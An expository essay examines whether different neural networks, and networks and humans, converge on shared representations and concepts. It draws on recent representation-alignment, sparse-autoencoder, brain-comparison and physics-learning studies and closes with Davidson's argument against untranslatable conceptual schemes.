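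Any pair of models might score low in such a crowded collection, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models that process the same kind of data. As the collection grew to a million items, the score at $k=1$ stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. These are easy cases because models from one family share much of their training. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different families, was also much more stable than the score for pictures and text.

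When Koepke and colleagues instead let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the agreement between pictures and text held steady. In a collection of a million, the trend for better language models to align more with vision disappeared at $k=10$ but returned when the neighbourhood covered 1%.

Poor captions explain only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had another AI model write descriptions of about 500 words for each image. This raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, lengthening the descriptions beyond 100 to 250 words brought no further benefit.

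The ImageNet tests also suggest that vision and language models share mainly the broadest directions of variation in their representations. One measure ranks all pairs of images by their distance in each representation and correlates the two rankings. Two vision models typically scored between 0.82 and 0.95, while a vision model and a language model scored only 51–58% as high. On CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the vision models' level. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three broadest directions in each representation, the rankings correlated at 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered this to 0.55. Those directions aren't just noise, since they are similar across models of the same kind.

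Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. But they also found that within single ImageNet classes, where only details are left to compare, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement among vision models, a larger share than for the collection as a whole. The models apparently share some detail too, at least for the kinds of object that ImageNet covers.

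They also checked whether the original trend had continued with newer language models. It had not continued on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, where models that beat the strongest one in the 2024 study aligned with vision no better than the end of the old trend would suggest. It had partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. Their result could therefore mean that networks converge on local but not global structure, or that they converge on relations but not distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities.

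You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. If each item is a town, the tree is the set of roads that connects all $n$ towns with the smallest total length, which takes exactly $n-1$ roads. They built this tree for each representation and counted the share of roads that appeared in both, regardless of length.

After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared significantly more roads than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the models' size. Across the pairs, the overlap also correlated strongly with the neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally.

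However, the tree is a less independent test of global structure than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always contains the road from each town to its nearest neighbour, and these roads make up at least half of the tree. Some of the close match with the neighbour score therefore follows from how the tree is constructed.

To test distances, You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and roads but gave each one a weight that depended on how well its two lengths, $D_A$ and $D_B$, agreed after rescaling:

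$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the threshold in the shuffling test. At $\tau = 1$, a road twice as long in one representation as in the other still gets half weight. At $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference cuts the weight to about 0.37, and a 5% difference cuts it nearly to zero. Alignment fell to about 85% of its original level at $\tau = 1$ and to under 6% at $\tau = 0.01$, and local and global scores fell almost equally.

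Much of that drop is automatic, since a stricter test always gives lower scores. But the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. If larger models were converging on the same distances, their advantage should have persisted.

The three 2026 papers agree on more than their titles suggest. All three find that vision and language models match far better than chance on which items belong together, and that more capable models generally match better in collections of about a thousand items. None finds convergence on the full geometry. They differ mainly over what to call the part that matches. Gröger and colleagues call it local, but Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test. The same objection applies to the tree, which You and colleagues also built from 1,024 items.

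Under the assumptions of the proof about contrastive learners, both distances and neighbours should match. The mismatch in distances suggests that real pictures and captions are far from the one-to-one views of the world that the proof requires, or that real networks are far from its ideal learners.

### Why neighbours might match when distances do not

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. They suppose that each item has a short list of attributes, and that a network represents the item by adding up one direction for each attribute:

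$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \text{noise}$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every network. $M(X)$ contains the weights that a particular network gives those attributes, and $A$ contains the network's own directions for them. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each entry by its weight.

A beagle and a wolf, for instance, are both furry, four-legged animals, so any network that registers these attributes will put them fairly close together. A network that weights tameness heavily will put them further apart than one that doesn't, but both networks will probably still put them closer to each other than to a tomato. Bangachev and colleagues proved that if the noise is small and the directions barely overlap, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which items are neighbours, though the weights can still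 change the distances.

Two of their experiments support this picture. In one, attribute-like features extracted from vision and language models often aligned better than the raw activations. In the other, language models and text-embedding models aligned better on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as one would expect if part of it were estimation error from too few examples. But they assume that all networks use one list of attributes, so their model can explain partial convergence without showing that the list is universal.

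Even networks that learn to predict the same environment can remain different. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a table with a block to push. The predictors had the same design, but each received its input from a different pretrained vision model. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors with input from transformers mostly became more similar to a reference predictor, but the one with input from a convolutional network did not.

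This system's representation was the least similar even in the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based systems. It planned badly in several of the environments, but poor performance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. How a network takes in the world seems to have a lasting effect on how it represents what happens there. Li and colleagues also joined layers from pairs of predictors with small trained adapters, and several of the combined systems could still plan well. Networks can therefore exchange information even when their representations don't have the same shape.

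### Do two networks have the same features?

The comparisons so far have been between whole representations. Interpretability researchers would like something more specific, a list of features that appear in every capable network. If such a list existed, they could reuse much of their work interpreting one model on the next.

Huh and colleagues cite early evidence for this from vision, where other researchers had found "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of models. In language models, as in Leela, single units are a poor guide to what the network represents, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild the original network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time.

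Before using this tool to compare two networks, we need to know whether it gives the same result twice on a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, differing only in their random starting values. They matched the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if its directions in both were very similar. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the features were shared. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so each dictionary had missed interpretable features that the other had found.

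The result depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder allows to be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across random starts with a limit of 64, about 56% with a limit of 128, and close to 0% with a limit of 256.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder, but most features either returned nearly every time or almost never did. Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial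 things such as fragments of words.

Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the network's activation space. If this is generally true, a failure to match features is weak evidence that two networks differ. The tool may just have had several equally good ways to divide up the same activity.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided part of this problem by comparing how features are arranged. They paired features that became active on the same words in two language models, then tested whether features that were close in one model had partners that were close in the other. The arrangements were much more similar than with random pairings. But they first removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, and kept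 only pairs with a top word in common. This filtering raised the similarity scores considerably, so the result applies to the features that match best.

A newer approach is to train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from four developers. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did. Labels for its features also carried over from one model to another. After training, Ognev and colleagues could connect a new model without changing the dictionary's features.

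This is strong evidence that a common vocabulary can describe all four models, but weaker evidence that the models developed it on their own. The procedure used to train the dictionary favors shared features because it rewards those that let one model's activity predict another's. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they studied. All four models had also learned from human writing, which could account for much of the common vocabulary.

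The same caution applies to crosscoders, a related tool for finding both common and distinctive features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used one to compare two separately trained language models, an ordinary network and a mixture of experts, which sends each input through only some of its parts. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features and only 910 specific to the mixture of experts. But as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains, standard crosscoders favour shared features, because training rewards features that help rebuild both models' activations. The true number of distinctive features could be considerably higher.

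### One task, two descriptions of the method

Two networks could have similar features and still compute with them differently. Researchers can best look for this in tasks small enough for them to work out a network's whole method. A common choice is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 59 numbers, 40 plus 30 is 70 minus 59, or 11.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two methods that small transformers seemed to use. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the "clock" method adds the angles of the two numbers, while the "pizza" method works from the point halfway between them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the networks associated with clocks as able to learn where to direct their attention, and those associated with pizzas as having to spread it evenly. A small change in design had apparently led to a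 different algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks follow the same method at a more abstract level. The method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. Each remainder rules out most of the numbers in that range.

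Since 59 is prime, it can't be divided evenly, so the networks use an approximate version. One group of neurons has a pattern that repeats 15 times over the 59 numbers, or about every 3.93 steps. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to those four above and four below it. This narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Other groups repeat at different intervals, and only the right answer fits them all. The paper found this structure in both a clock network and a pizza network, despite their low-level differences.

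Whether the two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. At a high enough level of abstraction, any two networks that add correctly use the same algorithm. The remainder account is more specific, because it predicts which numbers each neuron will respond to. Still, someone who had learned to read the clock network neuron by neuron would have to learn part of the pizza network from scratch. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case for convergence, since arithmetic is rigid in the way Minsky described and probably leaves few efficient methods to find.

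In 2025, Kumar and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic view of what training produces, called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They suggested that ordinary training can give a network the right outputs while splitting a single idea into disconnected pieces and tangling separate ideas together. They mainly compared small networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an evolutionary search guided by people and others by ordinary training. The evolved networks had much tidier internal representations. Koepke and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues as evidence that networks can agree in function while their representations differ.

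The result shows that two networks can behave identically on every input they will ever receive and still work differently. This isn't evidence that large models are equally disordered, because a network that only has to draw one picture has no need to generalise and so is under almost none of the pressure that should make large models converge.

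## Do machines share human concepts, or only one another's?

A set of networks could all represent images in the same way and still have little in common with people. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives a deliberately trivial example. If researchers trained many networks to count the red pixels in an image, all of them would represent that number, but nobody would expect to find it in a human brain. Untrained networks with random weights also share many dimensions of their response to photographs, because photographs have regular patterns of light and dark. Those dimensions match human brain activity much less well than the ones that trained networks share.

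Agreement with people is also hard to interpret, because either shared constraints or human data could produce it.

### Dimensions that networks share with brains

Chen and Bonner compared image networks with human brains one dimension at a time. A dimension is one of the independent directions along which a layer's activations vary. They took more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in their starting weights, design or task, and scored each on universality, which is how well the activations of other networks predict it, and brain similarity, which is how well human brain activity predicts it. The brain data came from eight people who viewed the same 872 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity.

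Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures. A small group scored high on both, and very few matched the brain without also being common among networks. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.65 across 19 network designs and 0.68 across nine training tasks. These correlations are partly due to the dimensions that account for most of a network's activity, which tend to score well on both measures. With that effect removed, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five most universal dimensions, its overall similarity to the visual cortex did not noticeably drop.

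The LessWrong post *universal dimensions of visual representation* calls this some of the strongest evidence so far for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is good evidence that quite different networks have something in common with people, but five dimensions are a tiny part of what a brain represents. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) reports consistent structure in people's responses to natural scenes across four orders of magnitude of dimensions, reaching into the thousands. A similarity score that barely changes when a network is reduced to five dimensions is mostly testing broad distinctions, as CKA did when researchers compared networks with each other.

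The main comparisons also used networks trained on similar photographs. In a preliminary check, Chen and Bonner examined networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared dimensions were again the most brain-like.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgments to find out what such dimensions contain. They used 22,248 photographs of everyday objects to reduce each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, then showed online participants the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension. For the dimensions that the fewest models shared, participants saw no common theme in 78% of cases. For the most widely shared dimensions, that figure was 4%, and 80% grouped the photographs at least partly by what they showed rather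 than only by appearance. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted neural activity in the visual cortex of two macaques.

This is encouraging for interpretability, but the dimensions unique to one model mattered as much to that model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. A researcher who could read only the shared dimensions would miss a lot of what the model represents.

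Greater ability doesn't seem to produce the shared dimensions either. In this study, a model's universality was unrelated to its size or its accuracy on ImageNet. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that as image classifiers reached and passed human accuracy, they became worse at predicting activity in the macaque visual cortex. If greater ability alone made machine vision more like biological vision, these predictions should have improved.

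### Which one doesn't belong?

Most large comparisons with human judgement use an odd-one-out task. A participant sees three objects, such as a lizard, a dog and a fern, and picks the one least like the others. A random guess matches another person's choice a third of the time. In THINGS, a standard collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, people agree about two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect model of the average person could not match individual choices much more often than that.

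Mahner and colleagues predicted human choices correctly 42% of the time using only the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions, and 37% of the time using the other half. The shared half is more human-like, but its accuracy is still much closer to chance than to a person's.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, explains how such a gap can arise. The team identified the 68 dimensions that best accounted for 4.7 million human choices, and the 70 that best accounted for 20 million choices derived from VGG-16, an older image classifier. The two overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions at about 0.80.

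Human and network dimensions that looked alike often differed on closer inspection. The network's "animal" dimension, for example, was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. The human dimensions mostly concerned what a thing is, while more of the network's concerned how it looks. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network chose the same odd one out using different dimensions. Matching choices are therefore weaker evidence of shared concepts than they appear.

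Vision models match human judgements least well on broad categories. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected separate sets of judgements for broad, fine and borderline distinctions in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. On the broad ones, standard vision models matched the majority choice 36–57% of the time, while people agreed with one another 62% of the time. One classifier placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar colours and textures.

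On the borders between classes, some classifiers reached 94%, above the human figure of 89%. They had trained on labels in which people drew this kind of border, so human data probably explains much of their success. But labels don't explain the whole pattern, because the best standard model on broad judgements was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and the worst was a classifier trained with them.

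Language models might do better, since they learn from human descriptions. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions from the odd-one-out choices of ChatGPT-3.5 and of Gemini Pro Vision, and most were easy to interpret. The dimensions also aligned well with human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces or places. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), concepts extracted from a Llama model also predicted human choices, though less well than other people's choices do.

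Whether a model appears to share human concepts can depend heavily on the task used to test it. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways to measure concepts: listing an object's features, rating the similarity of pairs, and choosing the odd one out. People's concepts had much the same structure with all three methods. For the language model, similarities based on its feature lists accounted for 78% of the variation in the human odd-one-out structure, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14%. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a good match on one task doesn't establish that a model has a human concept it will use in other tasks.

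Shani and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models trade compression against nuance. Categories save storage by treating different things alike, but they lose detail about each one. The models recovered broad human categories reasonably well but were poor at tracking how typical people consider each member. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measure, the models compressed more efficiently and people kept more nuance. People and machines therefore seem to have responded differently to limited resources, one of the constraints that should make minds alike.

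### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed that these errors, which many researchers had considered malfunctions, can result from networks learning real patterns in the data. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on many photographs altered and labelled this way, which looked mislabelled to people. The new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

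The new network could only have succeeded if the invisible patterns also predict the right category in ordinary photographs. So those photographs contain patterns that networks use and people don't perceive. Different networks can learn the same patterns, which is why an alteration designed to fool one often fools others too. These patterns are about the clearest example of concepts that machines share with one another but not with people.

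Metamers test for the opposite failure, in which a network treats things as the same when people see them as different. In colour science, where the term comes from, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. In 2023, Feather and colleagues constructed images and sounds that produced nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound. When they matched late-layer activations, people often couldn't recognise the results at all, though the network classified them the same way as the originals.

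Other networks, like people, often failed to recognise a network's metamers. Those they did recognise were generally the ones people recognised, so much of what separated a network from people also separated it from other networks. This agrees with the brain recordings, where the dimensions peculiar to one network were rarely human-like. Adversarial patterns are the exception, so researchers cannot simply treat agreement among networks as a sign of agreement with people.

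Later work suggests that the mismatch depends on the level of processing. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, found that people and a network aligned well on high-level image features but poorly on low-level ones. This is surprising, since the early stages of the visual system inspired the design of such networks. One suggested reason is that the network's first filters each covered only 7 by 7 pixels, so they missed coarse patterns. *MAME* also notes that when researchers attack the high-level activations of networks trained to resist adversarial examples, people can sometimes see the change of category too.

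### How human data makes machines agree

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatch they had found. They fitted a "teacher" model to human odd-one-out choices, used it to judge large numbers of new images, and trained other models to imitate its judgements. These models' agreement with people on broad categories rose to 66–69%, which is higher than people's agreement with one another. This is possible because the models were predicting the majority choice.

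The retrained models also became much more similar to each other. In the 2026 study of shared dimensions, Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that had undergone similar training and found that eight had gained in universality. Human data can therefore make models converge with each other as well as agree with people, so convergence among models that learned from people doesn't by itself show that the world caused it.

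A defender of the shared-world view could reply that the human judgements taught the models something true about the world. The retrained models also improved in other ways. For instance, they became better at classifying images from a single example of each class in 32 of 40 tests. However, people had also chosen the classes in those tests, so the improvement partly reflects a better fit to human categories.

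The same confusion affects comparisons between brains and language models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies to test a prediction of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that better models come closer to a common picture of reality. If brains also have that picture, better models should come closer to brains too. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, and one found that the benefit grows with the logarithm of model size.

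When another reviewed study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In a different study, a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence favours the hypothesis overall, but accept that neither size nor skill at predicting words fully explains the match.

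Even a clear trend would not have identified the cause. A person listening to a story and a model processing its text have both learned the story's language. The same problem arises in vision. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that these representations align with large language models. This might be because both track what is in a scene, or because the models have learned from people's descriptions of scenes.

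### Chess without human games

AlphaZero avoids most of these problems because it learned chess by playing against itself. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues searched its network for human concepts. They took many of these concepts from formulas that programmers had written for the chess engine Stockfish, and trained linear probes to detect them at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Many concepts became much easier to read from the activations as AlphaZero improved.

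Of the simple quantities tested, material, meaning the pieces each side has left, best accounted for the network's evaluation of a position early in training. The relative values of the pieces settled close to the ones in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook about five. King safety and mobility became important later in training.

These values follow from the rules, since a queen can attack far more squares than a pawn. This is probably the best evidence that the demands of a task can lead a machine to concepts people also have.

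But the method could find only concepts that the researchers had thought to look for. It shows that humans and the machine share some concepts, but not how many of the machine's concepts humans lack. Later work on teaching grandmasters has begun to explore that question. People also invented chess, and its rules may have survived partly because people can think about them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

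Planetary motion is a better test in that respect, because nobody designed gravity to be understood. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) raised the question of whether a learner with no knowledge of physics would arrive at the theories people use. Those theories may not be the simplest that fit the data, because physicists developed each one from its predecessor.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, with no human text at all. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then gave it a little further training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A system that had absorbed Newton's law should find this easy, because the law makes force a simple function of the two masses and the distance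 between the bodies:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best summarised the predictions, and it gave a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

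Results from the board game Othello suggest that such a network may learn only the distinctions its task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones. Similarly, Nayebi's theorem guarantees agreement only about distinctions that the tests require.

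The network failed with planets partly because of how it received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no information about which bins were adjacent. The network had to learn the layout of space from the data, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training to make long predictions stable, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

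With only the last two positions, the network came to represent force. Basic mechanics shows why. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's latest movement in a straight line. The only remaining unknown is the acceleration, $\vec a$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A linear probe could account for about 99.9% of the variation in force in this network, compared with about 90% in a network that used 100 positions.

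The network with 100 positions instead represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. Its predictions were more accurate because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues think the Newtonian network has the deeper understanding. For intelligibility, it matters more that both networks learned concepts people already had, and that the learner's memory determined which ones, even though the world and the task were the same.

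The result also depended partly on human knowledge of physics. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, and their probes could detect only quantities they had chosen in advance.

### Networks that agree on a theory

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks to find theories of moving objects and then compared the theories. For each physical system, such as a pendulum or a planet, a network learned one function of position and velocity. A final layer, the same for every system, predicted the acceleration by combining 172 expressions built from that function's derivatives.

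This design can express two standard formulations of mechanics. One uses the Hamiltonian, usually kinetic plus potential energy, and the other uses the Lagrangian, usually kinetic minus potential energy. Most networks trained on the same system from different random starts produced strongly correlated results. On a spring or a simple pendulum, more than 90% learned a function resembling the Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added harder systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian.

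The experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that more data can reduce disagreement between theories that people have already made available to the machine, but not that physics itself leads machines to a theory people already have. The researchers built the networks around the idea that derivatives of a single function determine an object's motion, which is a major discovery of human physics. They also described the objects in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian directly, while the Hamiltonian would have needed a further conversion.

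Even a correct theory could be hard to recognise. For a mass on a spring, the acceleration in suitable units is just minus the position, but one network spread this law over 42 terms with substantial weights. Fu and colleagues found that most of the terms were closely correlated and expressed much the same thing, but they already knew which law to look for.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

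The clearest way to separate the effects of shared constraints from those of human data would be to make them favour different concepts. Researchers could build a simulated world in which success depends on sorting objects one way, then write labels and descriptions based on a different way of sorting them. One group of networks would learn only from acting in this world, a second would also learn from the descriptions, and a third would learn from the descriptions alone. People who had never seen the descriptions would learn the same tasks. If the first group's concepts matched those people's, human data could not explain the match.

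The networks would also need to vary in memory, senses and design, since the orbit experiments show that a learner's limits can determine which concept it finds. The researchers would need to choose their measures in advance, including at least one that doesn't start from a list of human concepts.

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, though parts of it exist. Mahner and colleagues compared nine models trained on the same 15 million images, some with captions and some without. The models that learned only by matching images to captions had dimensions that were slightly less universal, but with so few models the difference was not significant. Captions therefore don't appear to be necessary for vision models to share dimensions with one another. However, people still took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and pointed the camera so that the object was easy to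 see.

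## Could there be a mind that no one could interpret?

Experiments can show that a particular machine shares some concepts with people, but not that every machine must. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought he could settle much of the question without experiments. He argued that we could never have grounds for thinking that something had a language, or beliefs of any complexity, unless we could translate most of what it said. If he was right, the idea of a mind that no one could interpret makes no sense.

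### A linguist with no dictionary

Davidson's argument depends on an account of interpretation that he developed from the work of his mentor, W. V. O. Quine. In 1960, Quine imagined a linguist living among people whose language she doesn't know at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how she might begin. A rabbit runs past and a villager says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said. She then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations. Suppose she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. If the villager answers "Evet" when another rabbit appears and "York" when an owl does, her guess has passed two tests.

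Quine allowed her no evidence except what the villagers accept or reject and what is happening around them, because he thought meaning contained nothing that behaviour could not reveal. (He also thought that rival translations would always fit this evidence equally well, which is a separate problem.)

Davidson changed the task of Quine's linguist from pairing foreign sentences with sentences of her own to working out what the world has to be like for each foreign sentence to be true. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the linguist's evidence as which sentences a speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, in which circumstances. After many encounters, the linguist might conclude that villagers accept "Gavagai" when they can see a rabbit and not otherwise. She takes this as evidence that "Gavagai", said by a villager at some moment,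 is true if and only if that villager can see a rabbit at that moment.

She can't do this for every sentence separately, because speakers understand countless sentences they have never heard. Davidson therefore wanted a theory that derives the truth conditions of whole sentences from their words and the rules for combining them. This requirement also helps rule out bad interpretations. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is true but useless to say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But a theory that gave this result by taking "Schnee" to mean grass would soon fail because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes, German speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!"

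### Charity

The linguist still has a problem, because whether people hold a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe. If a villager says "Gavagai" at the sight of a hare, the word may cover hares, or it may mean only "rabbit" and the villager has mistaken the hare for one. To tell which, the linguist needs to know what the villager believes, but she can't find that out without understanding the language.

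According to Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson took his solution from the decision theorist Frank Ramsey, who had faced a similar problem with two unknowns and held one fixed while solving for the other. Davidson held belief fixed by using the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons in a broadly logical way and is right about most things, especially things in plain view.

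Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday example. You and a friend are watching a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use the word "yawl" for boats that you call ketches. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that you use the word differently, so you reinterpret the word rather than conclude that your friend has a false belief about the boat. In thick fog, you might reasonably conclude that your friend misjudged the mast's position.

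Davidson's principle of charity allows for mistakes, as long as the interpreter can explain them. He considered charity a necessity rather than a kindness, because an interpreter has no basis for calling any particular sentence a mistake until she has matched most of the speaker's sentences with conditions in the world.

Interpretability researchers face the same kind of choice. When Leela's rook feature stayed inactive on most of the squares that fit its label, they could have concluded that the network had missed those squares. Instead, they suspected that the feature tracked a finer distinction than the label did, which amounts to reinterpreting the word.

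Charity can also mislead an interpreter who can't perceive what the other mind is responding to. In an adversarial example, a network might classify a picture of a dog as a cat because of a pattern people can't see. A person looking at the picture will think the network has made a mistake. Someone who knew about the pattern might conclude instead that the network's "cat" category differs from ours.

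### Triangulation

Assuming that the villager is mostly right doesn't tell the linguist what the villager is right about. Many things cause the villager to say "Gavagai", including the rabbit, the light it reflects, the pattern on the villager's retina and the dog that chased the rabbit out of the bushes. Davidson uses what he calls triangulation to explain why the belief is about the rabbit.

Triangulation needs two creatures that react to the same thing and to each other. Different light reaches the villager's eyes and the linguist's, but both their reactions can be traced back to the same rabbit. Each can also notice that the other is reacting to the rabbit. If the villager says "Gavagai" and the linguist looks at the wrong animal, the villager can correct her, which gives them both some idea of what it is to get something right or wrong.

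Davidson concluded from this that only creatures in communication with others can have thoughts at all. It seems to follow that a chess program that has only played against itself has no beliefs about chess, however well it plays. The same would be true of an intelligent animal that had always lived alone. Many people will find that hard to accept, and may prefer to treat triangulation as an account of how we find out what others think.

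### The argument against untranslatable minds

In his 1974 paper, Davidson argues against the view that different people, or different kinds of mind, might organise the world using systems of concepts, or "conceptual schemes", that cannot be translated into one another. He is suspicious of the usual examples, noting that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed Hopi and English could not be "calibrated" yet used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

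The core of the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind with a completely different conceptual scheme would have a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. To know that it was a language, we would need some test for being a language other than translation.
3. The available tests are that a language organises the world or our experience of it, or that it fits the world or our experience.
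4. Organising requires separate things to organise, and we could largely translate a language that picked out the same things as ours.
5. Fitting all the possible evidence is just being true.
6. We don't understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true except by way of translation.
7. So we can make no sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable.

The first premise depends on a close connection between thought and language. Davidson argues that it is hard to see how we could attribute complicated beliefs and intentions to someone whose words we could not translate. He also thinks that nobody can step outside their own concepts to compare them with another set.

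To support the fourth, he compares organising the world to organising a closet. You can arrange the shoes and shirts, but you would be baffled if someone told you to organise the closet itself without touching them. A language that organises things like rabbits, or events like stubbing a toe, already has a great deal in common with ours.

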